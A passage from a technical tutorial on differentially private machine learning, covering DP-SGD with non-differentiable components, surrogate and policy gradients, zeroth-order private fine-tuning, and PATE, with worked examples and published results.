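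A final check is to save the model, load it into a fresh copy, and confirm that both give the same outputs. According to its documentation, Opacus by default wraps the model in another object and adds "_module." to the name of every saved weight. If the loading code ignores names it doesn't recognise, it can skip all the trained weights without an error. Removing the prefix fixes this, and Opacus also has a mode that doesn't wrap the model.

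## Applying DP-SGD when part of the system is non-differentiable or closed

Many systems that people want to train privately contain a step that backpropagation can't go through. For example, the system may pick the highest-scoring document, search a database, or send text to a commercial language model that returns only an answer. DP-SGD's privacy proof doesn't require that step to be differentiable, but a missing derivative can leave no useful per-example gradients to clip.

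### What privacy needs and what learning needs

The privacy proof for DP-SGD needs one vector gᵢ per example, which may depend only on that example, the current parameters and fresh random numbers. Clipping limits the vector's length to C, and the noise hides a change of that size. The vector need not be a gradient, as Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) state explicitly in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*. Any calculation that handles each record separately can replace the gradient, and ε stays the same for the same σ, sampling rate and number of steps. *Duet* (2019), a programming language that checks privacy proofs automatically, likewise treats the gradient function as a black box and requires only that the program clips its output.

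A trainer could replace every gradient with a random vector. The run would have the same ε, but the model would learn nothing. Learning requires vectors that point towards lower loss on average, and derivatives provide them efficiently. A single backward pass gives the slope of the loss for every parameter, while finding the slopes by changing one parameter at a time would take a million extra evaluations of the loss for a model with a million parameters.

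### Why ReLU causes no trouble

ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but no derivative at exactly zero. Software uses a fixed value there, usually 0. This can't weaken privacy, because DP-SGD clips whatever vector results. It hardly affects learning either, because ReLU's output doesn't jump at zero and the slopes on both sides are correct.

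A step function, which outputs 0 for negative inputs and 1 for all others, also lacks a derivative at only one point. It blocks training because its slope is zero everywhere else, so all parameters before the step get a gradient of zero, even though a small change to a parameter could flip the output.

### Where the obstacle sits

Suppose a hospital wants a system that answers staff questions from a public collection of medical guidelines. Its private data are past questions, each with a reference answer. The system has four parts:

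1. A frozen encoder, which the hospital reaches through an API (a service that takes inputs and returns outputs), turns the question and each candidate document k into a vector φₖ.
2. A retriever with trainable weights w gives each document a score zₖ = w·φₖ and picks the highest.
3. A closed language model writes an answer based on that document.
4. A program compares the answer with the reference and returns a reward R, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

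*Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) trains a similar system without privacy. It adds a small trainable layer to a frozen encoder with 29 million parameters. The layer receives a reward of +1 or −1, depending on what a frozen language model outputs when given the chosen texts.

The hospital's encoder comes before the trainable weights, so no gradient has to go through it. Its vectors are inputs to the retriever, as the output of a fixed tokenizer is an input to a language model. The hospital can compute them once and store them. DP-SGD requires only that the encoder process each question separately, without normalising across a batch.

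The choice of document, the language model and the scoring program block training because they come between the weights and the loss. Suppose three documents have scores of 0.69, 0 and 0. A tiny change to w leaves the first document on top, so the answer and the reward stay the same and the gradient is zero. The language model would block the gradient anyway, because its API returns only text. If the software treats missing gradients as zeros, every batch sum contains only the added noise. Training then runs without an error message, uses up the privacy budget and moves w at random. Sampled text, tool calls and hard routing (sending each example to only one of several parts of a network) cause the same problem.

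The hospital can't use DP-SGD to train the closed language model itself, because it can't compute gradients for the model's weights or change them. It could switch to an open model, ask the provider to run DP-SGD, or use a method from the next section that needs only the model's outputs.

A module can also store or learn from private data. If the collection contained patients' notes instead of public guidelines, applying DP-SGD to the retriever would protect the questions but not the notes.

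### Surrogate gradients

When everything after the non-differentiable step is differentiable, the simplest fix changes only the backward pass. The forward pass uses the real step, and the backward pass uses a substitute derivative, called a surrogate gradient. The best-known version, the straight-through estimator, computes the derivative as if the step's output equaled its input.

Spiking neural networks depend on this technique. Their neurons imitate nerve cells by sending only zeros and ones. Each neuron builds up a potential V over several time steps and sends a 1, or spike, when V reaches a threshold. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *DPSNN*, trained such networks with DP-SGD. They set the threshold to 0.5 and replaced the derivative of the spike with

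1 − 2·|V − 0.5| if V is within 0.5 of the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

At V = 0.6, the true derivative is 0 and the surrogate is 0.8. At V = 1.2, both are 0. Backpropagation sums each image's gradient over ten time steps, and the software then clips the total once. The standard privacy proof applies unchanged, because each image still contributes one vector no longer than C. Ghost clipping also works, provided both backward passes use the same surrogate.

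The networks reached 97.7% accuracy on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, at ε = 3. On CIFAR-10 they reached 65.7% at ε = 8, well below the 81.4% that De and colleagues achieved with an ordinary network and a more elaborate training recipe. Private training can therefore work with surrogate gradients, but these results don't show how much the approximation reduces accuracy.

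Moshruba, Alouani and Parsa (2024), in *Are Neuromorphic Architectures Inherently Privacy-preserving?*, compared spiking and ordinary networks directly. They trained both with DP-SGD at values of ε from 0.22 to 2 and measured the average loss of accuracy compared with non-private training, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 19.6 | 12.6 |
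| CIFAR-10 | 34.4 | 27.9 |
| Breast Cancer (medical measurements) | 6.2 | 1.9 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 29.6 | 19.0 |

They took this as further evidence that spiking networks are inherently better at preserving privacy. But both kinds of network have the same privacy guarantee at the same ε, so the table compares only their accuracy. The networks also differ in more than their derivatives, so the surrogate may not be the reason for the smaller losses.

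*Characterizing Privacy Leakage in Spiking Neural Networks* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026) concluded that spikes do not protect privacy by themselves. The success of attacks depended on spike timing, neuron type and training method. The firing pattern also affected how much accuracy remained under DP-SGD at the same ε. Only clipping, noise and random sampling count towards ε. The inexact derivative does not, although Wang and colleagues had suggested that it makes people's data harder to recover.

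A surrogate adds no randomness but introduces bias, which can be severe. Suppose a network contains a switch b that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the loss is (b − 0.4)². The loss is 0.36 with the switch on and 0.16 with it off, so training should lower p to 0. The true slope of the average loss with respect to p is 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2 at every p. The straight-through estimator instead uses the slope of the loss at the drawn value of b, 2(b − 0.4), which averages 2(p − 0.4). At p = 0.9 that average is 1.0, which is five times too large, and at p = 0.1 it is −0.6, which has the wrong sign. Training with this estimator settles at p = 0.4, where the average loss is 0.24 instead of 0.16.

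Larger batches reduce the privacy noise but not the error a surrogate introduces into the gradients. If the surrogate only makes every gradient too long by the same factor, the trainer can correct for it by adjusting the clipping norm and the learning rate. These adjustments don't correct errors in direction, which add to the clipping bias.

### Gumbel-softmax and soft decision trees

Another repair replaces the hard choice with a smooth one in both passes. The retriever's scores can be turned into probabilities with the softmax function:

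pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 0.69, 0 and 0 give probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. One way to draw a document with these probabilities is to add a random number Gₖ = −ln(−ln Uₖ) to each score, where Uₖ is uniform between 0 and 1, and pick the document with the highest total. Gumbel-softmax keeps the random numbers but replaces the pick with weights:

yₖ = exp((zₖ + Gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((zⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

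The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to a hard choice. The table shows the effect for two documents, where the slope is the rate at which the leading document's weight rises with its score.

| τ | Weight of the leading document, totals 0.3 apart | Slope, totals 0.3 apart | Slope, totals 0.01 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 2.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | almost 0 | 20 |

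A high temperature gives steady but biased gradients, because they are computed for a blend of documents that the finished system will never use. A low temperature removes most of this bias, but it makes almost all gradients close to zero, while a few near-ties between documents produce very large ones. DP-SGD clips these large gradients, so much of the useful signal is lost. Private training therefore probably works best at a higher temperature than ordinary training.

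The random numbers need no separate privacy accounting if the software draws new ones for each example. They don't reduce ε either. When the clipping method uses two backward passes, both must use the same random numbers, because otherwise the software would measure the norm of one vector and clip another.

*Stochastic RAG* (2024) extends this kind of sampling to retrievers that pass several documents to a language model. But Gumbel-softmax can't fix the hospital's system. The closed language model accepts only text, so the hospital can't give it 57% of one document and 43% of another, and it returns no gradient for the weights. The hospital would need an open model that can process a weighted mixture of document vectors.

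Decision trees allow a similar relaxation. An ordinary tree sends each example left or right at every split, depending on a test such as whether a patient is over 60. A soft tree sends a share s = σ(v·x + c) of the example to the right and the rest to the left. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and v and c are trainable. The prediction is the average of the values at the ends of the branches, weighted by the share of the example that arrives at each. The slope of the prediction with respect to v is

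(share that reaches the split) × s(1 − s) × (right prediction − left prediction) × x.

This gradient is exact for the soft tree, so bias arises only if the trainer later turns the tree into a hard one. If every split divides examples evenly, a split on the tenth level receives 1/512 of each example and its gradient shrinks accordingly, but DP-SGD adds as much noise to its parameters as to those of the first split. About half of the 1,023 splits in a ten-level tree are on that last level, so shallow trees suit DP-SGD better.

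### Policy gradients

The hospital can train its retriever with a method from reinforcement learning that needs only the value of the reward. Instead of always picking the top document, the retriever draws document a with probability pₐ. Training then aims to raise the average reward J = Σₐ pₐRₐ. This average changes smoothly with w, even though each individual reward is 0 or 1. Since ∇pₐ = pₐ·∇ln pₐ, the gradient is

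∇J = Σₐ pₐ·Rₐ·∇ln pₐ,

which is the average of R·∇ln pₐ over random draws. This is the score-function or policy-gradient estimate. The language model and the scoring program affect it only through the number R, so the software never has to differentiate them. For the hospital's retriever, ∇ln pₐ is φₐ − Σₖ pₖφₖ, the chosen document's vector minus the average vector. Existing DP-SGD software can compute the estimate if the trainer uses −R·ln pₐ as the loss for each question and treats R as a constant.

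The estimate is unbiased before clipping, but its variance is high. For example, suppose each of the three documents has its own adjustable score, and only the second leads to a correct answer. The true gradient for the scores is (−0.125, 0.1875, −0.0625), with a length of 0.23. Three quarters of the draws pick a wrong document and give an estimate of zero. The other quarter give (−0.5, 0.75, −0.25), with a length of 0.94.

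Clipping turns some of this variance into bias. With C = 0.5, the true gradient would not be clipped, but the vector from a successful draw is cut from length 0.94 to 0.5. The average estimate then has length 0.125, about half the correct length. Clipping removes the most when the right document had a low probability of being drawn, which is when the retriever has the most to learn. If the right document has a probability of 0.9 and the other two have 0.05 each, a successful draw gives a vector only 0.12 long, which is not clipped.

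Averaging several draws for a question before clipping mostly solves this problem. With eight draws, fewer than 3% of the averages in this example are longer than 0.5. The question still contributes only one vector, so ε doesn't change. McKenna and colleagues designed JAX-Privacy's clipping function to work on groups as well as single examples, which suits this use.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward R also reduces the variance, and it leaves the average estimate unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the draw. The baseline can be a fixed number or be computed from other draws for the same question. It must not be computed from other examples in the batch, for the same reason that batch normalisation is unsafe.

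The remaining variance matters mainly when the model is small. In a batch of 4,096 clipped vectors, random draws typically change the mean by at most C/√4,096, or 0.016C. With σ = 1 and a million trainable parameters, the privacy noise on the mean has a length of about 0.24C, so the extra variance hardly matters. For a retriever with only 768 weights, the noise has a length of 0.007C, so the random draws can be the larger source of error.

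If there are few candidate documents, the hospital can try all of them and compute Σₐ pₐRₐ∇ln pₐ exactly, so the gradient has no bias or sampling variance before clipping. *REPLUG* (2023) trains a retriever in a related way, but without privacy. It scores the top 20 documents for each query by how much they help a frozen GPT-3 model predict the right text, and trains the retriever to favour the most helpful ones. The scoring requires a model that returns probabilities as well as text. Training runs for 25,000 steps with 64 queries each, which covers up to 32 million pairs of queries and documents.

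The number of calls matters more under DP-SGD because private training needs large batches. With 4,096 questions per batch and eight draws for each, 1,000 steps would take about 33 million calls to the language model. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, the hospital can store the reward for each pair and avoid repeated calls.

### Results from private reinforcement learning

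Zhao and colleagues tested this approach on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model writes eight answers to each problem, and a program checks the final results. Their method, DP-GRPO, gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + a small constant)

The average and standard deviation cover only the eight answers to the same problem. If two are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.62 and each wrong one about −0.54. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero.

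DP-GRPO combines the eight answers to each problem into one gradient and clips it to norm C, so adding or removing a problem changes the summed gradient by at most C. Clipping each answer's gradient separately would allow a change of 8C and require eight times the noise. Normalising the rewards across the whole batch would invalidate the bound.

The model trained only small LoRA modules, for 50 steps on MATH (competition problems) and 100 steps on GSM8K (school word problems) and CommonsenseQA (multiple choice). At ε = 8, the accuracies were:

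| Test | Before training | Private, advantages set to zero | Private, with rewards | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 49.1% | 48.9% | 51.6% | 52.1% |
| GSM8K | 70.7% | 71.1% | 74.3% | 75.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7% | 67.2% | 71.5% | 77.3% |

The runs with zero advantages used the same clipping and noise, but the rewards did not affect their updates. Their accuracy stayed close to where it started, so the rewards caused the improvement in the other runs. On MATH, about half of the gain came from putting answers in the format the checker requires. GSM8K is better evidence because its checker accepts any final number.

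On the two mathematics tests, the privacy noise was eight to nine times as long as the longest possible clipped gradient. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such noise matters little when a model has only a few points to gain, but matters more on tasks like CommonsenseQA, where private training achieved less than half the non-private improvement. They did not test this explanation separately, and all their results come from one small model.

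Training the model privately on the reference solutions, with an ordinary differentiable loss and the same ε, did not improve accuracy on MATH or GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, where the target is a four-token answer, it did as well as DP-GRPO. In a worked solution, most of the gradient comes from the intermediate steps, so the final answer contributes less to the clipped gradient. A non-differentiable reward therefore isn't necessarily a worse training signal under DP-SGD than a differentiable loss.

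Training on MATH with two answers per problem instead of eight took less than a third of the time and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

In an earlier experiment, described in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wu, Inan and colleagues used a private version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method, to train GPT-2 Large to complete film reviews. A separate model scored how positive the reviews were. The average score rose from −0.24 before training to 0.71 at ε = 1 and 3.20 at ε = 4, compared with 3.32 without privacy. PPO usually makes several passes over each batch, but they made only one, because every further pass uses the data again and complicates the privacy calculation.

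When a system makes a series of decisions for one person, the trainer should clip the gradient for the whole series. *Differentially Private Policy Gradient* (2025) gives a privacy guarantee for such a series, called a trajectory. It also limits how far each update can move the model, and finds that this limit must be balanced against the amount of noise.

### What the guarantee leaves uncovered

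In the hospital's system, DP-SGD limits what the published retriever weights reveal about any one question and its reference answer. Private documents in the retrieval collection need separate protection, because the system reads them every time it answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, note that attackers can write prompts that make a language model repeat the documents it was given.

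DP-KSA retrieves several documents and has the model write a separate answer from each. It then counts how many answers contain each word. If the k most frequent words are far enough ahead of the next one, no single document can change which words they are. DP-KSA checks this with a noisy test. If the test succeeds, the model writes the final answer from the question and those k words alone. If it fails, the model answers without any documents. Each new question uses the private documents again, so the privacy loss grows with use, unlike with a finished DP-SGD model.

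An ordinary decision tree built on private records also needs a different method, because its splits are choices, and a trainer can't add noise to a choice as it can to a number. For such cases, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) suggests the exponential mechanism, which picks better options with higher probability. Suppose one split classifies 60 patients correctly and another 50. Adding or removing a patient changes each count by at most 1, so choosing a split with probability proportional to exp(0.5 × count) is private with ε = 1. This picks the better split 99.3% of the time, but only 62% of the time if the counts are 51 and 50.

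A tokenizer built on private text can reveal details from it, such as an unusual name that appears as a single token in the vocabulary. Ponomareva and colleagues list tokenizers among the components that a trainer has to adjust or include in the privacy calculation. The simplest solution is to use a tokenizer built on public text.

The reward can also leak private data. Wu and colleagues point out that if a reward model learns from people's private preferences without DP-SGD, every later gradient depends on the whole preference dataset. This breaks the assumption that each example affects only its own vector, so they train the reward model with DP-SGD as well.

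*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies differential privacy only to the reward model. The original language model then generates several responses, and the reward model selects the best. This selection is post-processing, so it adds no privacy loss, and it avoids adding noise to the language model. In the paper's tests with Gemma-2B-IT, this method worked better than existing private methods at every ε tested.

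The hospital sends every private question to the companies that run the encoder and the language model, and ε does not limit what those companies see or keep. The service must also treat each request independently. If it remembers earlier requests, one question can affect the rewards for others, which breaks an assumption of the privacy proof. Even a time limit can have this effect, because a busy batch may cause some requests to time out. Zhao and colleagues identified this problem in their own reward checker but did not measure its effect.

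## Training privately without backpropagation

Surrogate and policy gradients get around a step that blocks backpropagation, but the trainer still has to backpropagate through the part that learns. Several private methods need no backward pass on the private data. Some of them change the model's weights, and others use only a model's outputs.

### Noise on the finished parameters

Abadi and colleagues rejected the crudest option, which is to add noise only to the finished parameters. This allows training to be any program that returns a model, but it requires a bound on how much one example can change those parameters.

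Such a bound does exist for some simple models. Suppose training minimises

(1/n)·Σ ℓ(θ, x) + (Λ/2)·‖θ‖²,

where n is a fixed public number and every ℓ is convex with a gradient no longer than G. The second term makes the total curve upwards by at least Λ in every direction. Removing one example changes the gradient of the total by at most G/n, so the lowest point moves by at most G/(nΛ). With G = 1, n = 10,000 and Λ = 0.01, that is 0.01. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, the Gaussian mechanism then adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.1 to each parameter, which a small model may well tolerate.

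A deep network's loss has no single lowest point, so a general bound requires tracking two training runs step by step. In the worst case, each step multiplies the distance between them by 1 + ηβ, where η is the learning rate and β is the largest curvature of the loss. If ηβ = 0.01, 10,000 steps can multiply a tiny difference by about 10⁴³. Real runs don't drift apart this much, but the noise has to cover the worst case, and that much noise would make the model useless.

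### One step of zeroth-order training

A zeroth-order method estimates a direction of improvement from loss values alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DPZERO*, and Tang, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Private Fine-tuning of Large Language Models with Zeroth-order Optimization*, developed nearly the same private version, which they call DPZero and DP-ZO. In DP-ZO, each step has six parts:

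1. Draw a batch by Poisson sampling.
2. Draw a random direction z, with one standard normal number for each parameter.
3. Compute every example's loss at θ + λz and at θ − λz, where λ is a small distance.
4. For each example, compute sᵢ = (ℓ(θ + λz, xᵢ) − ℓ(θ − λz, xᵢ)) / 2λ and clip it to the range from −C to C.
5. Add up the clipped numbers, add one draw of noise with standard deviation σC, and divide by the expected batch size L to get s̃.
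6. Update θ ← θ − η·s̃·z.

(Tang and colleagues clip before dividing by 2λ, which only changes the scale of C.)

Suppose C = 1, σ = 1 and L = 4, and the four examples give 0.3, −0.2, 5.0 and 0.1. Clipping cuts 5.0 to 1, which lowers the sum from 5.2 to 1.2, so this method has clipping bias too. If the noise is −0.4, the noisy sum is 0.8 and s̃ is 0.2. The loss is higher on the side of +z, so the parameters move in the opposite direction, by −0.2η·z. Without the third example the clipped sum would be 0.2, so that example changes it by exactly C.

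Only one number needs noise because z comes from a random number generator and carries no information about the data. The private examples affect the update only through the sum, and multiplying the noisy sum by z is post-processing. The accountant therefore returns the same ε as for DP-SGD with the same σ, sampling rate and number of steps.

Treating sᵢ·z as a per-example gradient and running DP-SGD on it instead would be far worse. In a model with a billion parameters, z has a length of about 31,600, so the clipping norm would have to be about 31,600 times as large, and DP-SGD would add noise on that scale to every coordinate.

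### What is lost in variance and steps

The zeroth-order method adds noise to only one number, but the resulting noise in the parameters is at least as long as in DP-SGD. In the earlier example, with a billion parameters, σ = 0.614, C = 1 and a batch of 512, the noise on DP-SGD's mean gradient had a length of about 38. The zeroth-order method adds noise of about 0.0012 to s̃ and multiplies it by z, which again gives a length of about 38. In practice the noise is often longer because DPZero typically needs a larger clipping threshold, as Zhang and colleagues found.

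The two methods differ in the rest of the update. If the true gradient has length 1, s̃ without noise is typically around 1 in size, so the zeroth-order update has a length of about 31,600 before the learning rate. The estimate is correct on average over all directions z, but even without privacy, only about one unit of that movement is along the gradient, and the rest is in irrelevant directions. Extra noise of length 38 adds little to this. This is why privacy reduces the accuracy of zeroth-order training so little, and also why that accuracy is often low even without privacy.

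Fine-tuning runs succeed with around 10,000 steps, although by the arithmetic used earlier for DP-SGD, the useful movement would catch up with the random movement only after about a billion. The usual explanation is that a pretrained model's loss is nearly flat in most directions, so random movement there does little harm. Zhang and colleagues describe this with the effective rank r, roughly the total curvature over all directions divided by the largest curvature in any one. If the direction with the i-th largest curvature has 1/i of the maximum, a model with 355 million parameters has an effective rank of only about 20. They prove that when the loss has effective rank r, DPZero's error depends on r and only logarithmically on the number of parameters. DPZero still needs more steps than private gradient descent, by a factor proportional to r.

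Trying K directions per step instead of one reduces the random movement from the choice of directions by a factor of √K. Each example then contributes K numbers, which the software can clip together as one vector, and the privacy noise in the parameters stays about the same length. This requires 2K forward passes per example instead of two.

*PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares DPZero with DP-AggZO, a method of this kind, run with 16 directions. On SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, the published F1 scores (a measure of word overlap with the reference answer) for Meta's OPT-6.7B at ε = 2 were 78.5 with DPZero and 82.9 with DP-AggZO. The extra directions didn't help on Llama 3.1 8B, where DPZero scored 88.4 and DP-AggZO scored 88.0.

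### Accuracy and memory compared with DP-SGD

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 512 examples per class. They compared DPZero with a private version of AdamW, a close relative of Adam. The accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Zeroth-order, no privacy | DPZero, ε = 6 | DP-AdamW, ε = 6 | AdamW, no privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 92.5 | 92.2 | 91.6 | 93.1 |
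| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 50.8 | 49.3 | 49.0 | 56.6 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another) | 80.4 | 77.8 | 81.5 | 86.4 |
| MNLI (the same, more varied text) | 69.2 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| RTE (the same, small dataset) | 72.8 | 71.9 | 77.3 | 83.6 |
| TREC (type of question) | 88.9 | 87.6 | 89.9 | 95.9 |

Adding privacy lowers accuracy by at most 2.6 points for DPZero and by up to 7.6 for DP-AdamW, but DP-AdamW is still more accurate on four of the six tasks. A small drop does not make a private method accurate if its non-private version is already weak. On MNLI, for example, zeroth-order training without privacy is less accurate than DP-AdamW.

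DPZero used much less memory than DP-AdamW on SST-2 (2,668 MiB against 17,126 MiB) because a forward pass can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. A DPZero step was also faster, at 0.35 seconds against 2.12, but DPZero ran for 10,000 steps and DP-AdamW for 1,000, which comes to about 58 minutes for DPZero and 35 for DP-AdamW. Zhang and colleagues caution against comparing the times directly, since they depend on the implementation.

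Tang and colleagues tested larger models from the OPT family on SQuAD, with 1,000 training examples and ε = 1. The F1 scores were:

| Model | DP-ZO, LoRA | DP-SGD, LoRA | DP-ZO, all weights | DP-SGD, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 75.3 | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| OPT-2.7B | 80.3 | 79.4 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 81.3 | 79.5 | 79.1 | – |
| OPT-13B | 82.3 | 82.1 | 82.2 | – |
| OPT-30B | 82.5 | – | – | – |
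| OPT-66B | 84.1 | – | – | – |

With LoRA, the two methods perform about equally. When all the weights are trainable, DP-SGD leads by more than two points on both models that have results for both methods. The DP-SGD columns have no results for models that a straightforward implementation couldn't handle. This isn't a limit of DP-SGD itself, since He and colleagues had already used it to fine-tune the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by clipping gradients on each device separately.

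Training all the weights of OPT-2.7B on texts of 512 tokens took 39.6 GB of memory with ghost clipping and 11.7 GB with DP-ZO. At 2,048 tokens, DP-ZO needed 15.6 GB, while every version of DP-SGD that Tang and colleagues tried, even with LoRA, ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU. These tests stored all activations. DP-SGD uses much less memory if it recomputes them during the backward pass. With recomputation and 16-bit numbers, DP-SGD with LoRA still needed more than 8 GB at 2,048 tokens, and DP-ZO needed 6.2 GB.

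Storing the fine-tuned model also takes little space, because anyone with the original model can rebuild it from the list of random seeds and noisy step sizes, which takes up less than 1 MB for 10,000 steps.

Zeroth-order training gains much less than DP-SGD from additional data, so the tests on 1,000 examples overstate how well it compares. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a small RoBERTa at ε = 3 on QNLI, a task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. With 1,000 examples, DP-ZO reached 76.2% and DP-SGD 73.3%. With all 104,743 examples, DP-ZO reached 79.9% and DP-SGD 87.4%. Zeroth-order training without noise reached only 80.0%, so the random directions, not privacy, limited its accuracy.

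Results at very small ε conflict. Tang and colleagues' OPT-13B scored 80.1 on SQuAD at ε = 0.5, compared with 86.9 without privacy. Ertan and colleagues found that DPZero scored at or barely above chance on SST-2 for every ε below 1. They used a much smaller model, OPT-1.3B, and trained all of its weights. They also took their settings from DP-AggZO, so poor tuning may explain part of the failure.

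Zeroth-order training has a clear advantage when a trainer wants δ = 0, a guarantee with no chance of failure. This guarantee requires Laplace noise or something similar, which works well for a single number but badly for a long vector. At ε = 4 and δ = 0, DP-ZO raised OPT-13B's SQuAD score from 46.2 before training to 73.5. DP-SGD with Laplace noise reached only about 47, even at ε = 15.

### Using public data to choose the direction

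If random directions are the main problem, better directions should help. Gong and Li (2025), in *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data*, take them from ordinary gradients on a small public dataset. They propose three versions of their method, PAZO:

- PAZO-M averages the public gradient with the private zeroth-order estimate.
- PAZO-P computes gradients on a few public batches and draws z only from combinations of them. With six batches, the search has six dimensions instead of millions.
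- PAZO-S tries a step along each public gradient and keeps the one with the lowest noisy loss on the private examples.

In all three, the private data affect the model only through a few clipped and noisy numbers. The accuracies for an image network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Public data | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP-SGD | no | 46.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% |
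| DPZero | no | 47.0% | 48.2% | 48.1% |
| DOPE-SGD (gradients on private data) | yes | 64.8% | 70.9% | 72.9% |
| PAZO-M | yes | 70.9% | 71.3% | 70.5% |

Training on the public images alone reached 66.1%, so the private data added about five points to PAZO-M's accuracy. That accuracy is almost the same at ε = 0.1 as at the looser ε = 3, which makes PAZO-M the best choice in the table when privacy is very strict. PAZO-M took 0.05 seconds per step and DP-SGD took 0.42.

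The comparison is unfair to DP-SGD in one respect, because Gong and Li used a batch size of 64 for every private method and DP-SGD depends on large batches. De and colleagues reached 81.4% with a better recipe, though at a looser guarantee of ε = 8. Each result in the comparison also comes from a single run. The public images were 4% of CIFAR-10's own training set, with slightly unbalanced classes, and few trainers have public data that close to their private data. When Gong and Li made the imbalance severe, PAZO-M's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 66.7% at ε = 1.

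### Whether the random direction protects privacy by itself

Zeroth-order updates are already very random, so both groups that developed the private versions asked whether the added noise is necessary. *On the Inherent Privacy of Zeroth Order Projected Gradient Descent* (Gupta, Razaviyayn and Sharan, 2025) proved that it is.

In their counterexample, the loss on a record x is ‖x‖·‖θ‖², and every record is zero. The loss is then zero everywhere, so both evaluations agree for any direction z and the parameters stay where they are. If one record is replaced with a nonzero one, the parameters move with probability 1, unless they started at zero. A random direction can hide how large the change was, but not whether there was one. Anyone who sees whether the parameters moved can therefore tell which dataset the trainer used, so no finite ε holds for any δ below 1.

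This argument assumes that the observer sees an individual step. Gupta and colleagues also considered an observer who sees only the final model, when training starts from a random point. For some convex loss functions, the privacy loss still grows faster than linearly with the number of steps. Hiding the intermediate steps can help when noise is added. *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (Chien, Chen and Li, 2025) proves a privacy bound that levels off as training continues, though for a modified method that uses a hybrid form of noise.

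Typical data leak less than these worst cases. Tang and colleagues tested how well an attack could tell which examples were in the training data, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without added noise, the attack scored 1.00 against ordinary training and 0.71 against zeroth-order training. It scored about 0.71 against DP-SGD at ε = 10 too, and 0.56 against DP-ZO at ε = 4. The random directions therefore make this attack harder, but they don't guarantee privacy.

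*PACZero* itself offers a different guarantee, called PAC privacy. The trainer forms 128 subsets from a pool of 1,000 records, with each record in half of the subsets, and secretly picks one subset. At each step, the strictest version moves the model along +z or −z according to the majority of all 128 subsets. The secret choice therefore doesn't affect the model, and the model contains no information about it. This version still reached 90.1% accuracy on SST-2 with OPT-1.3B. But every record in the pool can influence the majority, and the guarantee hides only which subset the trainer picked, so it can't replace differential privacy for someone whose record is in the pool.

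### What zeroth-order training needs from a model

Zeroth-order training uses only losses, so it avoids the two most awkward requirements of fast DP-SGD, which are reading activations and output gradients and having a rule for each type of layer. Fused kernels, tied weights and unusual layers therefore cause no difficulty. The method still needs a separate loss for each example, so batch normalisation and losses that compare examples remain unsafe.

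The loss doesn't have to be differentiable either. The hospital from the previous section could shift its retriever's weights by λz and −λz, have the closed language model answer questions with each version of the retriever, and compare the rewards. The shift has to be large enough to change which document ranks first for some questions, since otherwise every difference in reward is zero.

The trainer still needs access to the model's weights to shift them. With a closed API, the trainer can change only the input. If the API accepts vectors in place of words, zeroth-order training can tune those vectors as a prompt. Most APIs accept only text, which can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the trainer has to choose among whole prompts.

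A trainer can use the exponential mechanism to choose between prompts privately. Suppose the trainer writes 20 prompts without looking at the private data, then counts how many private questions the model answers correctly with each one. If one prompt leads all the others by 20 questions, the mechanism picks it 99.9% of the time at ε = 1. The model's provider still sees every question.

### PATE: private teachers vote on public examples

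*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. PATE protects the training data by restricting the outputs of the models trained on it. The trainer splits the private data into separate parts and trains one model, a teacher, on each part by any method. The teachers then vote on labels for public, unlabelled examples. For each example, the trainer adds noise to the vote counts and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A new model, the student, learns from these labels, and the trainer publishes only the student.

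One private example can affect only one teacher, and so at most one vote on each question. Suppose 250 teachers vote on a handwritten digit. If 210 choose 7 and 40 choose 1, neither noise of around 20 votes nor a change in one teacher's vote will change the result. If the vote is 130 to 120, the noise may well change it.

On MNIST, 250 teachers labelled 100 images, and the student reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% without privacy. The ε is this low partly because the teachers mostly agreed. Since their agreement depends on the private data, the value of ε can reveal information about that data, and publishing it safely takes an extra step.

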